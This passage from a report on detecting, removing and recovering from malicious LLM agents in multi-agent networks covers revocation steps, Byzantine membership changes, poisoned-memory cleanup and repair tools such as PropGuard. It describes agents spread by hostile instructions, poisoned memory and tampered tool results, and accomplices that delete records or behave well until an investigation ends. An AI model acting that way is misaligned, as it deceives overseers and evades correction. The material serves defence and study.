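3. Revoke the suspect's credentials and any access it has delegated to other agents. If possible, pause the suspect as well.
4. Deal with its unfinished tasks.
5. Save evidence, including its memory, instructions, messages and tool records.
6. Terminate it.

Step 3 is easy to leave incomplete. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a support system that checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using sensitive functions. Cancelling a key in such a system may have no effect until the stored result expires. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request and refusing any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry.

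Delegated access is harder to trace. If a suspect has started two other agents and given each a token for the customer database, cancelling the suspect's own token may leave the other two tokens working. Operators can find these tokens if the system has recorded every grant, and an expiry time limits the damage from any they miss. A stolen token that expires after 15 minutes is much less useful than one that lasts a month. The joint guidance recommends both measures.

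How to handle an unfinished task depends on how far it has got. Suppose the suspect handles refunds and has 40 open. It hasn't started 25, has drafted 12, and has sent three to the bank without getting a reply. The substitute can take over the first 25. It should redo the 12 drafts from the customers' original requests, since the suspect wrote them. Someone has to ask the bank what happened to the last three, because sending them again could pay the customers twice.

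When an agent shuts down, the evidence most at risk is the text the model was working from, which the harness may discard. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for developers of highly capable agents, has a list of responses in which collecting evidence comes before shutting down unwanted activity. The advice is about agents that break rules without instruction from an operator or attacker, but investigators of a planted or infected agent need the same records.

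Changing the order causes different problems:

| Change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Terminating the suspect before starting a substitute | The role is empty, and agents that depend on it wait or work around it |
| Revoking access before redirecting new work | New tasks go to an agent that can't complete them |
| Reassigning unfinished tasks before revoking access | Both agents complete the same task, such as paying an invoice |
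| Saving evidence before revoking access | The suspect keeps acting, or deletes records, during the copying |
| Terminating the suspect before revoking access | Stolen keys still work, and so do agents the suspect has started |
| Terminating the suspect before saving evidence | Investigators lose the text that might show where the attack came from |

If the suspect can transfer money, operators should probably revoke its access first and accept that a few tasks will fail. Even in the normal order, steps 2 and 3 should happen within seconds of each other, because the sudden lack of new work alerts the suspect while it still has its keys.

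Removing an agent can also alert other malicious agents. An accomplice may notice that the suspect no longer replies, or that a new agent has taken over its role. The accomplice can then delete records, use its own access before losing it, or behave well until the investigation ends. Operators can reduce this risk by preparing substitutes for all the suspects and revoking their access at the same time.

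But tracing accomplices takes time, and the first suspect stays active in the meantime. Operators could quietly limit its most dangerous permissions, although it may notice that too. The secrecy can't last long, because the remaining agents have to agree on the new membership. Routine restarts provide some cover, since an accomplice that sees agents restart every day learns very little from one more restart.

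### Keeping the system running or stopping it

Sometimes operators should accept an outage. In their May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. They also recommend designing systems to keep working in part when some functions fail, and to return to a known-good version when agents behave unpredictably. They don't say whether stopping or continuing should take priority when one agent is malicious and the others are still doing useful work, but they put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

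The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that follows this advice can usually stop its agents without much harm. But the agencies also note that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence, where an outage could do serious harm.

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) strengthens the case for acting quickly. It concerns attack tools in which LLM agents automate parts of a break-in. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at US government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but they let attackers work faster and hit more targets. CISA wants organisations to approve and test containment measures, and decide who may carry them out, before an attack.

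Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, summed up the CISA alert as a call for speed, though the alert is more about preparation. It is also about outside attackers, so it applies to an organisation's own agents only by analogy. I think the analogy holds for preapproval, because a malicious agent can send hundreds of requests while its operators look for someone with the authority to stop it.

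Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that on 1 December the FBI's director promoted a six-step approach intended partly to keep essential services running.

If a single alarm shuts down the whole system, an attacker can stop it just by setting off an alarm, and ordinary detection errors will cause constant outages. In a network of 100 honest agents, a detector with a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each agent would raise at least one false alarm in about 87 percent of checks, if the errors are independent.

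Castro and Liskov explain that if an attacker floods the network to prevent a replica from recovering, administrators can stop accepting requests and finish the recovery over a private network. This interrupts the service but gives the attacker no advantage, because an attacker who can block the recovery could have blocked the requests as well.

A rough calculation can help with less clear cases. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 an hour, there is a 20 percent chance that a malicious agent is still active, and such an agent would do $200,000 of damage an hour. Continuing to run the system has an expected cost of $40,000 an hour, so stopping is better. If the operators can switch off payments alone, and this reduces the possible damage to $20,000 an hour, the expected damage falls to $4,000 an hour. Keeping the rest of the system running is then better if the pause in payments costs less than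 $6,000 an hour. Expected costs are a poor guide when a single action could cause a death or destroy the only copy of a record.

Keeping the system running makes most sense when operators know which agents are compromised, have clean replacements ready, and can undo the agents' actions or have a person approve them first. The case for it is stronger if an outage would endanger people, as it might in a hospital or a power grid.

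Stopping the system makes more sense when operators can no longer rely on the removal process. An attacker who controls the orchestrator or the service that issues keys can sabotage every step, so operators need a way to shut the system down from outside it. Stopping also makes more sense when there are more malicious members than the design allows. In the network of six replicas, two malicious ones void the guarantee, and further votes may make things worse. An infection can also spread faster than operators can remove infected agents. If each infected agent infects another every two minutes and operators need five minutes to remove each one, they will never catch up by removing agents one at a time.

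Operators can settle much of this before an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing a policy that sets out the response to each kind of incident, enforcing it automatically, and holding regular drills. They also advise verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work, so a shutdown may last much longer than the removal.

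## How do the remaining agents reach agreement again?

After a removal, the remaining agents need the same list of members, because the list determines whose votes count and how many votes a decision needs. Voting on the list is circular, because the agents must already know who the members are to count the votes. The suspects are also still members when the vote begins.

Attackers can exploit a rule that suspends suspects' votes. Suppose a network has seven members, two of them malicious, and a decision needs five votes. If an accusation is enough to suspend a member's vote, the attackers can accuse two honest members. That leaves three honest voters and two malicious ones, but a group of five can tolerate only one malicious member.

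The standard approach lets suspected members vote under the old rules. In a group of seven with two attackers, where removing a member takes five votes, the five honest members can remove both attackers without their help. To remove an honest member, the attackers would have to persuade three honest members to vote with them. Weighting votes by reputation doesn't solve the circular problem of needing agreement to decide whose votes count, because the members would then have to agree on the weights.

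An operator can avoid the vote by issuing the list directly, which suits a network where an orchestrator assigns all the work. But a compromised orchestrator can then expel any agent, and the agents still have to adopt the new list at the same point.

### Changing the membership

Distributed-computing researchers have carefully studied changes of membership, which they call reconfigurations, although *It's not a lie if you don't get caught* (2026) notes that most agreement protocols don't explicitly address them. Paxos and Raft, two well-known protocols for machines that may crash but don't send false messages, treat the change as a special entry in the log, the numbered list of decisions that every member carries out in the same order. BFT-SMART extends this idea to networks with malicious members and adds or removes one member at a time.

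*BMS* (2021) describes how a new member joins such a network:

1. The newcomer sends the current members a request, as an ordinary user would.
2. The current members give the request a place in the log and finish every entry before it. They also wait until a separate membership service shows the current list.
3. They send the newcomer the application's data, the new membership list and whatever else it needs to run the protocol.
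4. The new membership takes over, and each member of the old one votes to record the new list with the membership service.

Members leave by a similar procedure. A newcomer that gets its data from a single member might receive a false version. If up to f members may be malicious, the newcomer can wait until f + 1 members have sent identical copies, because at least one of those members must be honest.

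The log matters because two groups can form if members switch lists at different points. Take the earlier network of four, in which D is malicious and a decision needs three votes. The group votes to replace B, which is honest, with a newcomer, E. C and E learn that the change has passed and start using the new list of A, C, D and E. A and B haven't heard yet and still use the old list of A, B, C and D. D can vote with both groups, giving A, B and D three votes under the old list and C, D and E three under the new one. The two groups can then make contradictory decisions, each of which looks valid to the group that made it.

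A log prevents this by fixing the entry at which the membership changes. If the replacement of B is entry 100, the old members decide every entry through 100 and the new members decide every entry after it. A can't vote on entry 101 until it has processed entry 100, which gives it the new member list. A network that works on several entries at once can schedule the switch for a later entry, such as 110, so that entries already in progress finish under the old list.

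The order of the changes also matters. In the example, the old and new groups had only D in common because the network removed B and added E in one step. If it adds E first, a decision takes four votes out of five. Any four of the five share at least two members with any three of the original four, and at least one of those two is honest. The same is true when the network then removes B, as long as every agent has finished the first change before the second begins. Replacing D would have been safer than replacing B even in one step, because any three of the old four and any three of the new four would have shared at least one of A, B and C.

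### The protection left after a removal

Seven members can tolerate two malicious ones under the 3f + 1 rule. After the network removes two members, the remaining five can tolerate one, and a decision needs four votes instead of five. If the members didn't lower the threshold, every decision would need all five votes, and a single crash would stop the network.

How safe the five are depends on whom the network removed. The next table assumes that exactly two of the original seven were malicious.

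| Members removed | Malicious members left among the five | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both malicious | 0 | The network can tolerate one new attacker |
| One malicious, one honest | 1 | The network still works but can't tolerate another attacker |
| Both honest | 2 | The attackers can block every decision by staying silent |

Even in the last case, the attackers can't get two contradictory decisions approved. Any two sets of four votes share at least three members, so at least one honest member would have to vote for both decisions.

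One replacement brings the network to six members, which still tolerate only one attacker. A second replacement restores the original protection. Restarting a member safely while tolerating an attacker takes six members, so with only five, operators may want to postpone routine restarts until a replacement has joined, although this gives any hidden attacker more time.

### When a third or more were malicious

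An ordinary reconfiguration fails once a third or more of the members are malicious. Suppose a network has nine members, four of them malicious, and a decision needs six votes. The attackers can approve one decision with two honest members and a contradictory one with two others. The two honest pairs then hold conflicting histories, and the attackers could help each pair expel the other.

But the attackers have signed both decisions, so their signatures prove their guilt. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2024), in *ZLB*, use this proof to repair a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many machines maintain together. Their system works in five phases:

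1. **Decision.** The members vote on the next set of transactions using Polygraph, the accountable protocol described earlier.
2. **Confirmation.** Each member waits to hear from more members than the decision itself required, in case others decided differently. The network carries on with new decisions in the meantime.
3. **Exclusion.** A member that holds proofs against at least a third of the network stops the current decision and ignores messages from the guilty members. The rest then vote on whom to expel.
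4. **Inclusion.** In a separate vote, the remaining members choose as many replacements as they expelled, drawing evenly on the proposals that the vote has accepted.
5. **Reconciliation.** The members merge the conflicting histories.

In the network of nine, a member can rule out a contradictory decision once eight members, including itself, confirm the same one. At least four of those eight are honest, which leaves at most one other honest member. Together with the four attackers, that member has only five votes, too few for a contradictory decision. Seven confirmations are not enough, because two honest members might remain, and they and the attackers would have enough votes. In a larger network, confirmation also takes at least eight ninths of the members, so it may never finish if some of them stay silent.

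The exclusion phase solves the circular problem by removing a member's vote only on proof of wrongdoing, which attackers can't produce against an honest member. Honest members may begin with proofs against different culprits, but they share their proofs, remove each newly proven culprit from the list of voters and recount. A decision always needs two thirds of the voters left on the list. After the exclusion, honest members still accept some decisions that carry expelled members' signatures, because other honest members may have made those decisions before learning of the fraud.

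Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli separate the decision on whom to exclude from the decision on whom to add, so that proposals from the same members don't determine both. Even if all the new members are malicious, the malicious share doesn't rise, because each replaces a proven culprit. If they cause another disagreement, the network expels culprits again and draws on candidates it hasn't tried. The malicious share eventually falls below a third if the pool contains enough honest candidates.

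To merge the histories, ZLB combines the transactions from both and sorts them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. If Alice had $1 million and sent it to both Bob and Carol, the payment that is sorted first succeeds and the other fails. The system compensates the recipient of the failed payment from deposits that members had to pay in advance.

LLM agents can combine two lists of payments in the same way, but they cannot combine some pairs of decisions. If half the agents decided to revoke a key and the other half to keep it, they need a rule for which decision to follow. They may also have to reverse actions that either group has already taken.

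### How many attackers ZLB can survive

ZLB can recover as long as fewer than five ninths of its members are faulty. This limit comes from the exclusion phase. With n members, f of them faulty, the proofs remove at least n/3. The rest can agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty:

f − n/3 < (n − n/3) / 3, which gives f < 5n/9.

With 90 members, the limit allows 49 faulty ones. Expelling 30 of those leaves 60 members, of whom at most 19 are faulty, just under a third.

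This is more than half the network, but most of those attackers must be "alive but corrupt", meaning they try to cause disagreement when they can and otherwise follow the protocol. The rest, who must make up fewer than a third of all members, may be Byzantine. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli argue that this assumption suits blockchains, where members earn money by staying online and can steal money by causing disagreement. The assumption is less convincing for a team of LLM agents, because a saboteur that wants the team to miss a deadline gains nothing from contradictory decisions and can do its damage by not replying.

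ZLB also assumes that the attacker can't keep taking over different members during a repair. If the attacker can compromise replacements as fast as they join, the malicious share may never fall below a third.

In a companion report, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, give a more general limit. Agreement is possible if

n > 3t + d + 2q,

where t members can do anything, d members send contradictory messages but don't otherwise hold up decisions, and q members fail only in ways that can't cause disagreement, such as by staying silent. A network of seven can therefore tolerate three faulty members if there is one of each kind, since 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. It can tolerate only two that may do anything. To reach this limit, members must expel proven liars while a decision is still in progress.

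Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli tested ZLB on up to 100 rented cloud machines. Without attackers, 90 machines on two continents processed 16,626 transactions per second, 5.6 times as many as HotStuff, a well-known protocol that can't recover from disagreement. The researchers then made almost five ninths of the members malicious and slowed the messages between groups of honest members. With delays typical of real cloud traffic, attackers who voted inconsistently barely managed to cause a single disagreement. With 10-second delays and 100 members, they caused up to 52 conflicting proposals. When attackers instead sent different proposals to different groups, they caused up to 165 conflicting proposals with 5-second delays.

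With the same share of malicious members, larger networks were harder to split, because the attackers took longer to coordinate and honest members had more time to compare signatures. When delays were long, exclusion took about 57 seconds and inclusion about 21. Merging two blocks of 10,000 transactions took only 41 milliseconds, even when every transaction conflicted.

Other published limits appear to contradict one another. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024) note that a 1983 result allows agreement with up to 99 percent of members malicious, while later results rule it out above a half, or above a third when message delays have no known limit. They trace the conflict to whether each model assumes that clients, the users who rely on the network's decisions, are always online and can talk to one another. Operators who recorded every message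 during an attack may therefore be able to settle a dispute that someone who connects afterwards cannot.

### Agreeing on a number

Robots and sensors often have to agree on a number, such as a direction or a temperature. Their values only have to converge, and each device may exchange messages only with its neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple rule for this, called W-MSR. It assumes that at most F of any honest node's neighbours are malicious. In each round, every honest node does the following:

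1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values that are above its own. If there are fewer than F of these, it discards them all. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it has kept.

Suppose F = 1, a sensor reads 20 degrees, and its neighbours report 18, 19, 21, 22 and 90. The sensor discards 18 and 90 and averages 19, 20, 21 and 22, which gives 20.5. A plain average of all six values would be 31.7.

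The rule always keeps the honest nodes' values between their lowest and highest starting values, but it doesn't always make them converge. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to two nodes in the other. One group starts at value a, the other at b, and F = 2. Every node discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no value ever changes. This happens even though no node is malicious and at least five nodes would have to fail to disconnect the network.

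Convergence depends on a property called r-robustness. A set of nodes is r-reachable if at least one node in it has at least r neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets of nodes that don't overlap, at least one set is r-reachable. In the example, every node has only two neighbours in the other group, so the network isn't 3-robust.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR always works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. Robustness guarantees that, between the group of honest nodes with the highest values and the group with the lowest, at least one group contains a node with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. At most F of those neighbours are malicious, so at least F + 1 are honest. If the node is in the high group, it discards at most F lower values, so it keeps at least one value from an honest node outside its group, which lowers its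 own value. The two groups therefore can't stay apart forever.

Removing k nodes from an r-robust network leaves it at least (r − k)-robust. The proof is short:

- Choose any two non-empty sets of the remaining nodes that don't overlap.
- Both sets also existed in the original network, so one of them contained a node with at least r neighbours outside its set.
- The removal took away at most k of those neighbours, so the node still has at least r − k.

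A (2F + 1)-robust network that loses F nodes is therefore at least (F + 1)-robust. With F = 2, it goes from 5-robust to at least 3-robust. If the nodes keep discarding two values on each side, their values still converge as long as no malicious node remains. If they discard only one on each side, each node can tolerate one malicious neighbour, because 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. With F = 1, the network may drop from 3-robust to 2-robust, which isn't enough to guarantee convergence if there is another attacker.

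These figures are worst cases. A fully connected network of ten nodes is 5-robust, and losing two nodes only reduces it to 4-robust. But operators can't easily check the robustness of a large network after a removal. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that a slightly more general version of this check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Building robustness in is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a newcomer preserves r-robustness if it receives messages from at least r existing nodes. Such a newcomer doesn't restore robustness already lost, but a replacement that takes over all the removed node's links does, because it recreates the original network.

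Links also change when robots move. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) considers robots that follow a leader's value, and its guarantee requires a stricter form of (2F + 1)-robustness at all times. Without a leader, the network only has to be robust enough at regular intervals. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes, one of them malicious, that was certain to be robust enough in only one round out of ten. The values still converged, but more slowly. A removal that briefly weakens the network may therefore only delay agreement.

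A malicious node can still hold its own value constant to choose where the result falls within the range of the honest nodes' starting values. This does little harm if the honest nodes' temperature readings are between 19 and 21 degrees. It could be expensive if honest agents' estimates of a contract's price range from $10,000 to $100,000.

### Agreement among LLM agents

The rate at which LLM agents agree on an arbitrary number depends on the model and the size of the group. In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, the larger of two models reached valid agreement in 67.4 percent of runs without malicious agents, compared with 15.8 percent for the smaller one. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four agents to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen.

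Warning the agents about attackers also made agreement harder. The larger model succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1 percent when they said that some might be present. There were no malicious agents in either case. After a removal, operators may want to tell the remaining agents what happened, but this could make an agent so suspicious of the others that it delays the recovery without being malicious itself.

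Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent made the success rate collapse, usually by stalling the group, although attackers had to send everyone the same messages. The stopping rule probably helped the attackers, because it required votes from at least two thirds of all agents. With four attackers among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. Four attackers is also one more than the 3f + 1 rule allows in a group of twelve.

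Anand and Pappas found that more time didn't solve the problem. With 15 honest agents and six or nine malicious ones, the honest agents almost never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter described earlier, which discards extreme proposals, worked even when it wasn't set to the exact number of attackers. In one test, it always discarded the six highest and six lowest proposals:

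| Malicious agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the pattern suggests that after removing some suspects, operators can leave the filter at its old setting in case they missed an attacker. The agents in this test were fully connected. In a sparser network, discarding too many values can prevent the agents from agreeing, as the eight-node example shows.

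The filter even worked with more attackers than the theory allows, probably because the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Nobody had told them about the filter, and they proposed numbers near the top or bottom of the permitted range. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that attackers who stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it. They also tested a network in which some agents weren't linked to each other. With up to four attackers, these agents usually agreed without the filter, so it added little.

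These experiments involved single numbers, and it isn't clear how to apply the filter to plans or written answers, which have no highest or lowest value. Groups of LLM agents usually agree on these by debate or voting, which are also vulnerable to a single attacker. Berdoz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wolf and colleagues in which several models combined their answers, and one deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of using several.

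Some systems give more weight to agents that say they are confident, so attackers can gain influence by claiming to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) includes such attackers in its tests, along with agents that give misleading answers.

When a decision has a fixed set of options, such as whether to expel an agent, each agent can choose one, and ordinary software, rather than the agents, can handle the voting and determine when they have agreed. A Byzantine agreement protocol can then ensure that every honest agent records the same decision, though it doesn't improve the agents' choices.

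### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The number experiments had no right answer. Berdoz and colleagues counted an agreement as valid if an honest agent had started with the agreed number. Byzantine protocols often provide a similar guarantee, which stops attackers from inserting a value of their own but doesn't help if the honest agents are mistaken.

Suppose a network of seven agents removes two attackers, and the other five all agree that a software package is safe. If each agent has a 20 percent chance of wrongly calling an unsafe package safe, and their errors are independent, all five will make that mistake for about one in 3,000 unsafe packages. But if they share a model and a poisoned source, all five could be wrong together as often as a single agent is, 20 percent of the time.

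Even after the attackers are removed, the remaining agents may agree on something false, because infected agents may still believe what the attackers told them. These agents can follow the voting rules and still outvote an agent that has the correct answer. The same can happen when agents agree on a number. If four of five temperature sensors sit next to a heater, W-MSR may discard the only accurate reading as extreme.

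Agreement is still valuable when the agents have to act together. It prevents two of them from paying the same refund and ensures they all use the same membership list. But someone has to check the customer's order to find out whether the refund was due.

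## What do removed agents leave behind, and how is it cleaned up?

The false beliefs of infected agents are only part of what a removed agent leaves behind.

| What remains | How it can still do harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in shared memory | Agents that never dealt with the attacker read them as fact | Delete them and correct the work that used them |
| Messages that other agents accepted | They survive in the receivers' notes and summaries | Clean each receiver's memory |
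| Files, including code and saved skills | They take effect when an agent next opens or runs them | Restore trusted versions |
| Accounts and keys | They give other agents a way in | Delete the accounts and replace the keys |
| Tasks handed to other agents | Honest agents keep following the attacker's instructions | Cancel the tasks or restart them from the original request |
| Actions outside the network | The money or the email has already gone | Take a new action that offsets the old one |
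| Models trained on contaminated runs | They may repeat the behaviour without any hostile input | Withdraw the model or retrain an earlier version |

Few systems can undo any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of them. All 27 date from 2025 or later, and the survey found no work that reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

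### Cleaning a poisoned memory

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, includes one of the rare direct tests. The experimenters planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory, tried seven ways of cleaning it, and gave each a score:

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

ER measures how much of the poison the method removed, UR how much useful content it kept, and RR how well the memory resisted the poison's return. H is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. A method that removes half the poison, keeps all the useful content and has an RR of 0.9 scores 0.6.

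Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. They search for injected commands and leaked secrets, whereas the planted entries were plausible false statements. Deletion by source fully removed four of the five kinds of poison in the test. The exception was a kind that *memorywire* calls "entangled", presumably because it was mixed with legitimate material.

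Deleting memory entries by source requires accurate records of where each one came from. In *MemLineage* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs each entry with a key belonging to the user, agent or tool that wrote it. But if an honest agent reads a false claim on a hostile web page and saves it in its own words, the entry carries a trusted agent's genuine signature. To find such an entry, operators have to know what the agent read before writing it.

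### Tracing the damage

Database researchers faced this problem long before LLM agents existed, because honest transactions that read a corrupted value write new corrupted values. Ramanathan, Panda and Hu (2012), in *A Grouping Model for Prompt Agent based Damage Assessment*, represent the problem as a dependency graph. Each piece of data is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends on the first. Any node reachable from a corrupted node by following the arrows may be corrupted too.

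Suppose a company's purchasing network removes a malicious agent that had falsely written in shared memory that Supplier K passed its safety audit. The logs record what happened after that.

1. Agent A, which screens suppliers, read the entry and put K at the top of its shortlist.
2. Agent B, which places orders, read the shortlist and ordered $40,000 worth of parts from K.
3. Agent C, which plans production, read the shortlist and wrote a schedule that relied on K's parts.
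4. Because of that schedule, C ended the contract with the previous supplier, L.

The graph has two branches:

- false entry → A's shortlist → B's order from K
- false entry → A's shortlist → C's schedule → the end of L's contract

To trace the damage, operators mark the false entry, then mark everything that used a marked item, and repeat until they find nothing new. The first pass adds the shortlist, the second adds the order and the schedule, and the third adds the end of L's contract. The entry reached three agents and two decisions, but only A read it directly, so checking only the agents that had opened it would have missed both decisions.

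How much work operators mark depends on how finely they trace. Suppose that in the same task, B also updated a delivery address from a customer's email. Tracing by transaction marks everything B did in that task, including the address, while tracing by data item marks only the order. Ramanathan and colleagues trace by data item, which leaves less to undo.

Tracing by data item is harder with LLM agents because a model takes in its whole context at once, and the log doesn't show which sentence influenced which part of the output. The address probably had nothing to do with the shortlist, but a list of what B read can't prove that. In a network where agents read most of one another's messages, cautious tracing may mark nearly everything. It can also miss damage if agents communicated through an unrecorded channel.

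Damage can keep spreading while operators trace it, so Ramanathan and colleagues stop all transactions when tracing starts. They divide the graph of dependent items in advance, keeping long chains together, so that several programs can trace different parts in parallel. In one small simulation, this method needed 4 updates to the shared list of damaged items, compared with 5 to 12 with random division.

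Operators can follow only the links that the system recorded at the time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, recommends that a record of a deleted memory include the evidence against it, the claims and actions that depended on it, and the steps taken to recover. Zep Agent Skills already uses such links, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). It connects each saved skill to the past runs that support it, and if someone deletes one of those runs, it withdraws the skill from search until the skill has been repaired.

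### Checkpoints, replay and compensation

The simplest repair is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system from before the attack. This requires no tracing, so it also removes damage inside the system that tracing would have missed. But it discards all the honest work done since the checkpoint. Suppose the false entry about K dates from Monday, the operators find it on Thursday, and the network has written 2,000 items in between. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the entry discards all 2,000 to remove the four that depended on the entry. The operators also have to know when the attack began, because a checkpoint from Tuesday would bring the false entry back.

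Selective repair keeps the honest work. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system for repairing hacked computers. Retro records which actions affected which others, rolls back the direct effects of the attacker's actions, and then reruns the legitimate actions they influenced. In the purchasing example, the operators would delete the false entry and have A write a new shortlist. If K is still at the top, perhaps because it has since passed a real audit, B and C have nothing to redo.

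Replay is less exact with LLM agents because their output can vary even when the input is the same. A might now choose a third supplier for reasons unrelated to the false entry, and the replay would then change work that the attack never affected. Operators can limit this by reusing the recorded output of every step whose inputs haven't changed. The steps they do rerun need to produce sound results, but those results don't have to match what the agent would have written without the attack.

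Repair may also have to cross from one organisation's systems to another's. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extended selective repair to connected services, some of which may be offline when the repair begins. The system recovered from four realistic attacks. Running it on an existing web application increased processor time by 19 to 30 percent and took 6 to 9 kilobytes of storage per request.

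None of these methods can reverse a payment. Restoring a checkpoint can cause a second payment by erasing the network's record of the first, and replaying the payment step would also send the money again. Operators therefore need to keep the record of outside actions through any rollback and block such actions during replay. They can then compare the original action with the replayed decision. If an agent refunded $900 and the replayed decision is to refund $600, the remedy is to ask the customer for $300 back.

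Asking for the $300 is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an old one without erasing it. University of Washington lecture notes give the examples of cancelling orders after the 2010 "Flash Crash" in US share prices and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach.

Compensation is often incomplete. K may accept the cancellation of B's order if K hasn't shipped the parts, but L may demand a higher price to renew its contract or refuse to renew it at all. Operators can correct a false email, but the recipient may already have acted on it. They can replace a leaked password, but they can't make leaked medical records private again.

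The agent that took an action may also no longer have permission to reverse it. If the operators revoke B's access when they start the cleanup, someone else needs the authority to cancel B's orders. *Always-On Agents* found no benchmark that tests rollback after the original authority has lapsed.

### PropGuard: repairing the source

*PropGuard*, published in May 2026, automates tracing and replay for groups of LLM agents. It is designed to repair the point where the infection began, whereas INFA-GUARD rewrites every infected agent's reply.

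1. It builds a graph with one node for each agent in each round. The node contains the agent's reply, the messages it received, its memory and its tool results. Arrows connect each agent's successive rounds and show which messages other agents used.
2. A small neural network gives each node a risk score based only on the reply, which is quicker than examining everything in the node.
3. Starting from the riskiest nodes, a language model called the inspector follows the arrows, choosing which node to add next and when to stop. Its training rewarded it for finding the nodes that simulated attacks had actually reached.
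4. Another model examines the selected nodes and discards the harmless ones. For each harmful node, it decides whether the problem came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A harmful node that no other harmful node leads to counts as a source.
5. It repairs each source, for example by suppressing a hostile instruction or producing a new reply, and the agents that depended on it redo their work.

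The next table shows the percentage of agents compromised in randomly connected networks. For each attack, the middle column gives the best result among the seven other defences.

| Attack and test data | No defence | Best other defence | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions, commonsense questions (CSQA) | 44.7 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| Hostile instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) | 44.3 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
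| Hostile instructions, mathematics (MATH) | 26.7 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Manipulated tool results (InjecAgent) | 48.3 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| Poisoned memory (PoisonRAG) | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

PropGuard also had the lowest percentage for every attack in chains, trees and stars, although the inspector had trained only on randomly connected networks.

Much of this success depended on complete records. When PropGuard received only the agents' replies, without their messages, memories and tool results, the share of compromised agents rose from 7.3 to 23.0 percent for tool attacks and from 7.7 to 25.7 percent for poisoned memories. Following the arrows mattered about as much, since the share was 24.0 and 27.3 percent respectively when PropGuard simply selected the riskiest nodes instead.

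The tests didn't involve payments or other lasting actions, so redoing the work took only time and computing power. The inspector was trained on simulated attacks whose true paths the experimenters knew, and a real attacker may spread harm in ways that the training didn't cover. Even in these tests, nearly one agent in five was still compromised after the repair when the attack used hostile instructions on commonsense questions.

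### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution is the more general problem of finding the agent and step that caused a task to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest if a run contains several. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels.

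The best early LLM results on this benchmark were only 53.5 percent accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2 percent in naming the step. Two methods from 2026 do much better by narrowing the possibilities before a model answers.

DuoTrace (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*) learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes these and the steps directly connected to them to an existing attribution method. EMFA (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*) works backwards from the failed answer, marking where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents kept repeating something that didn't work. A model then judges which of up to four possible corrections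 would have made the task succeed.

The next table gives their accuracy on Who&When, with DuoTrace feeding a method called CORRECT. EMFA's overall figures are averages weighted by the number of failures.

| Failures | DuoTrace: agent | DuoTrace: step | EMFA: agent | EMFA: step |
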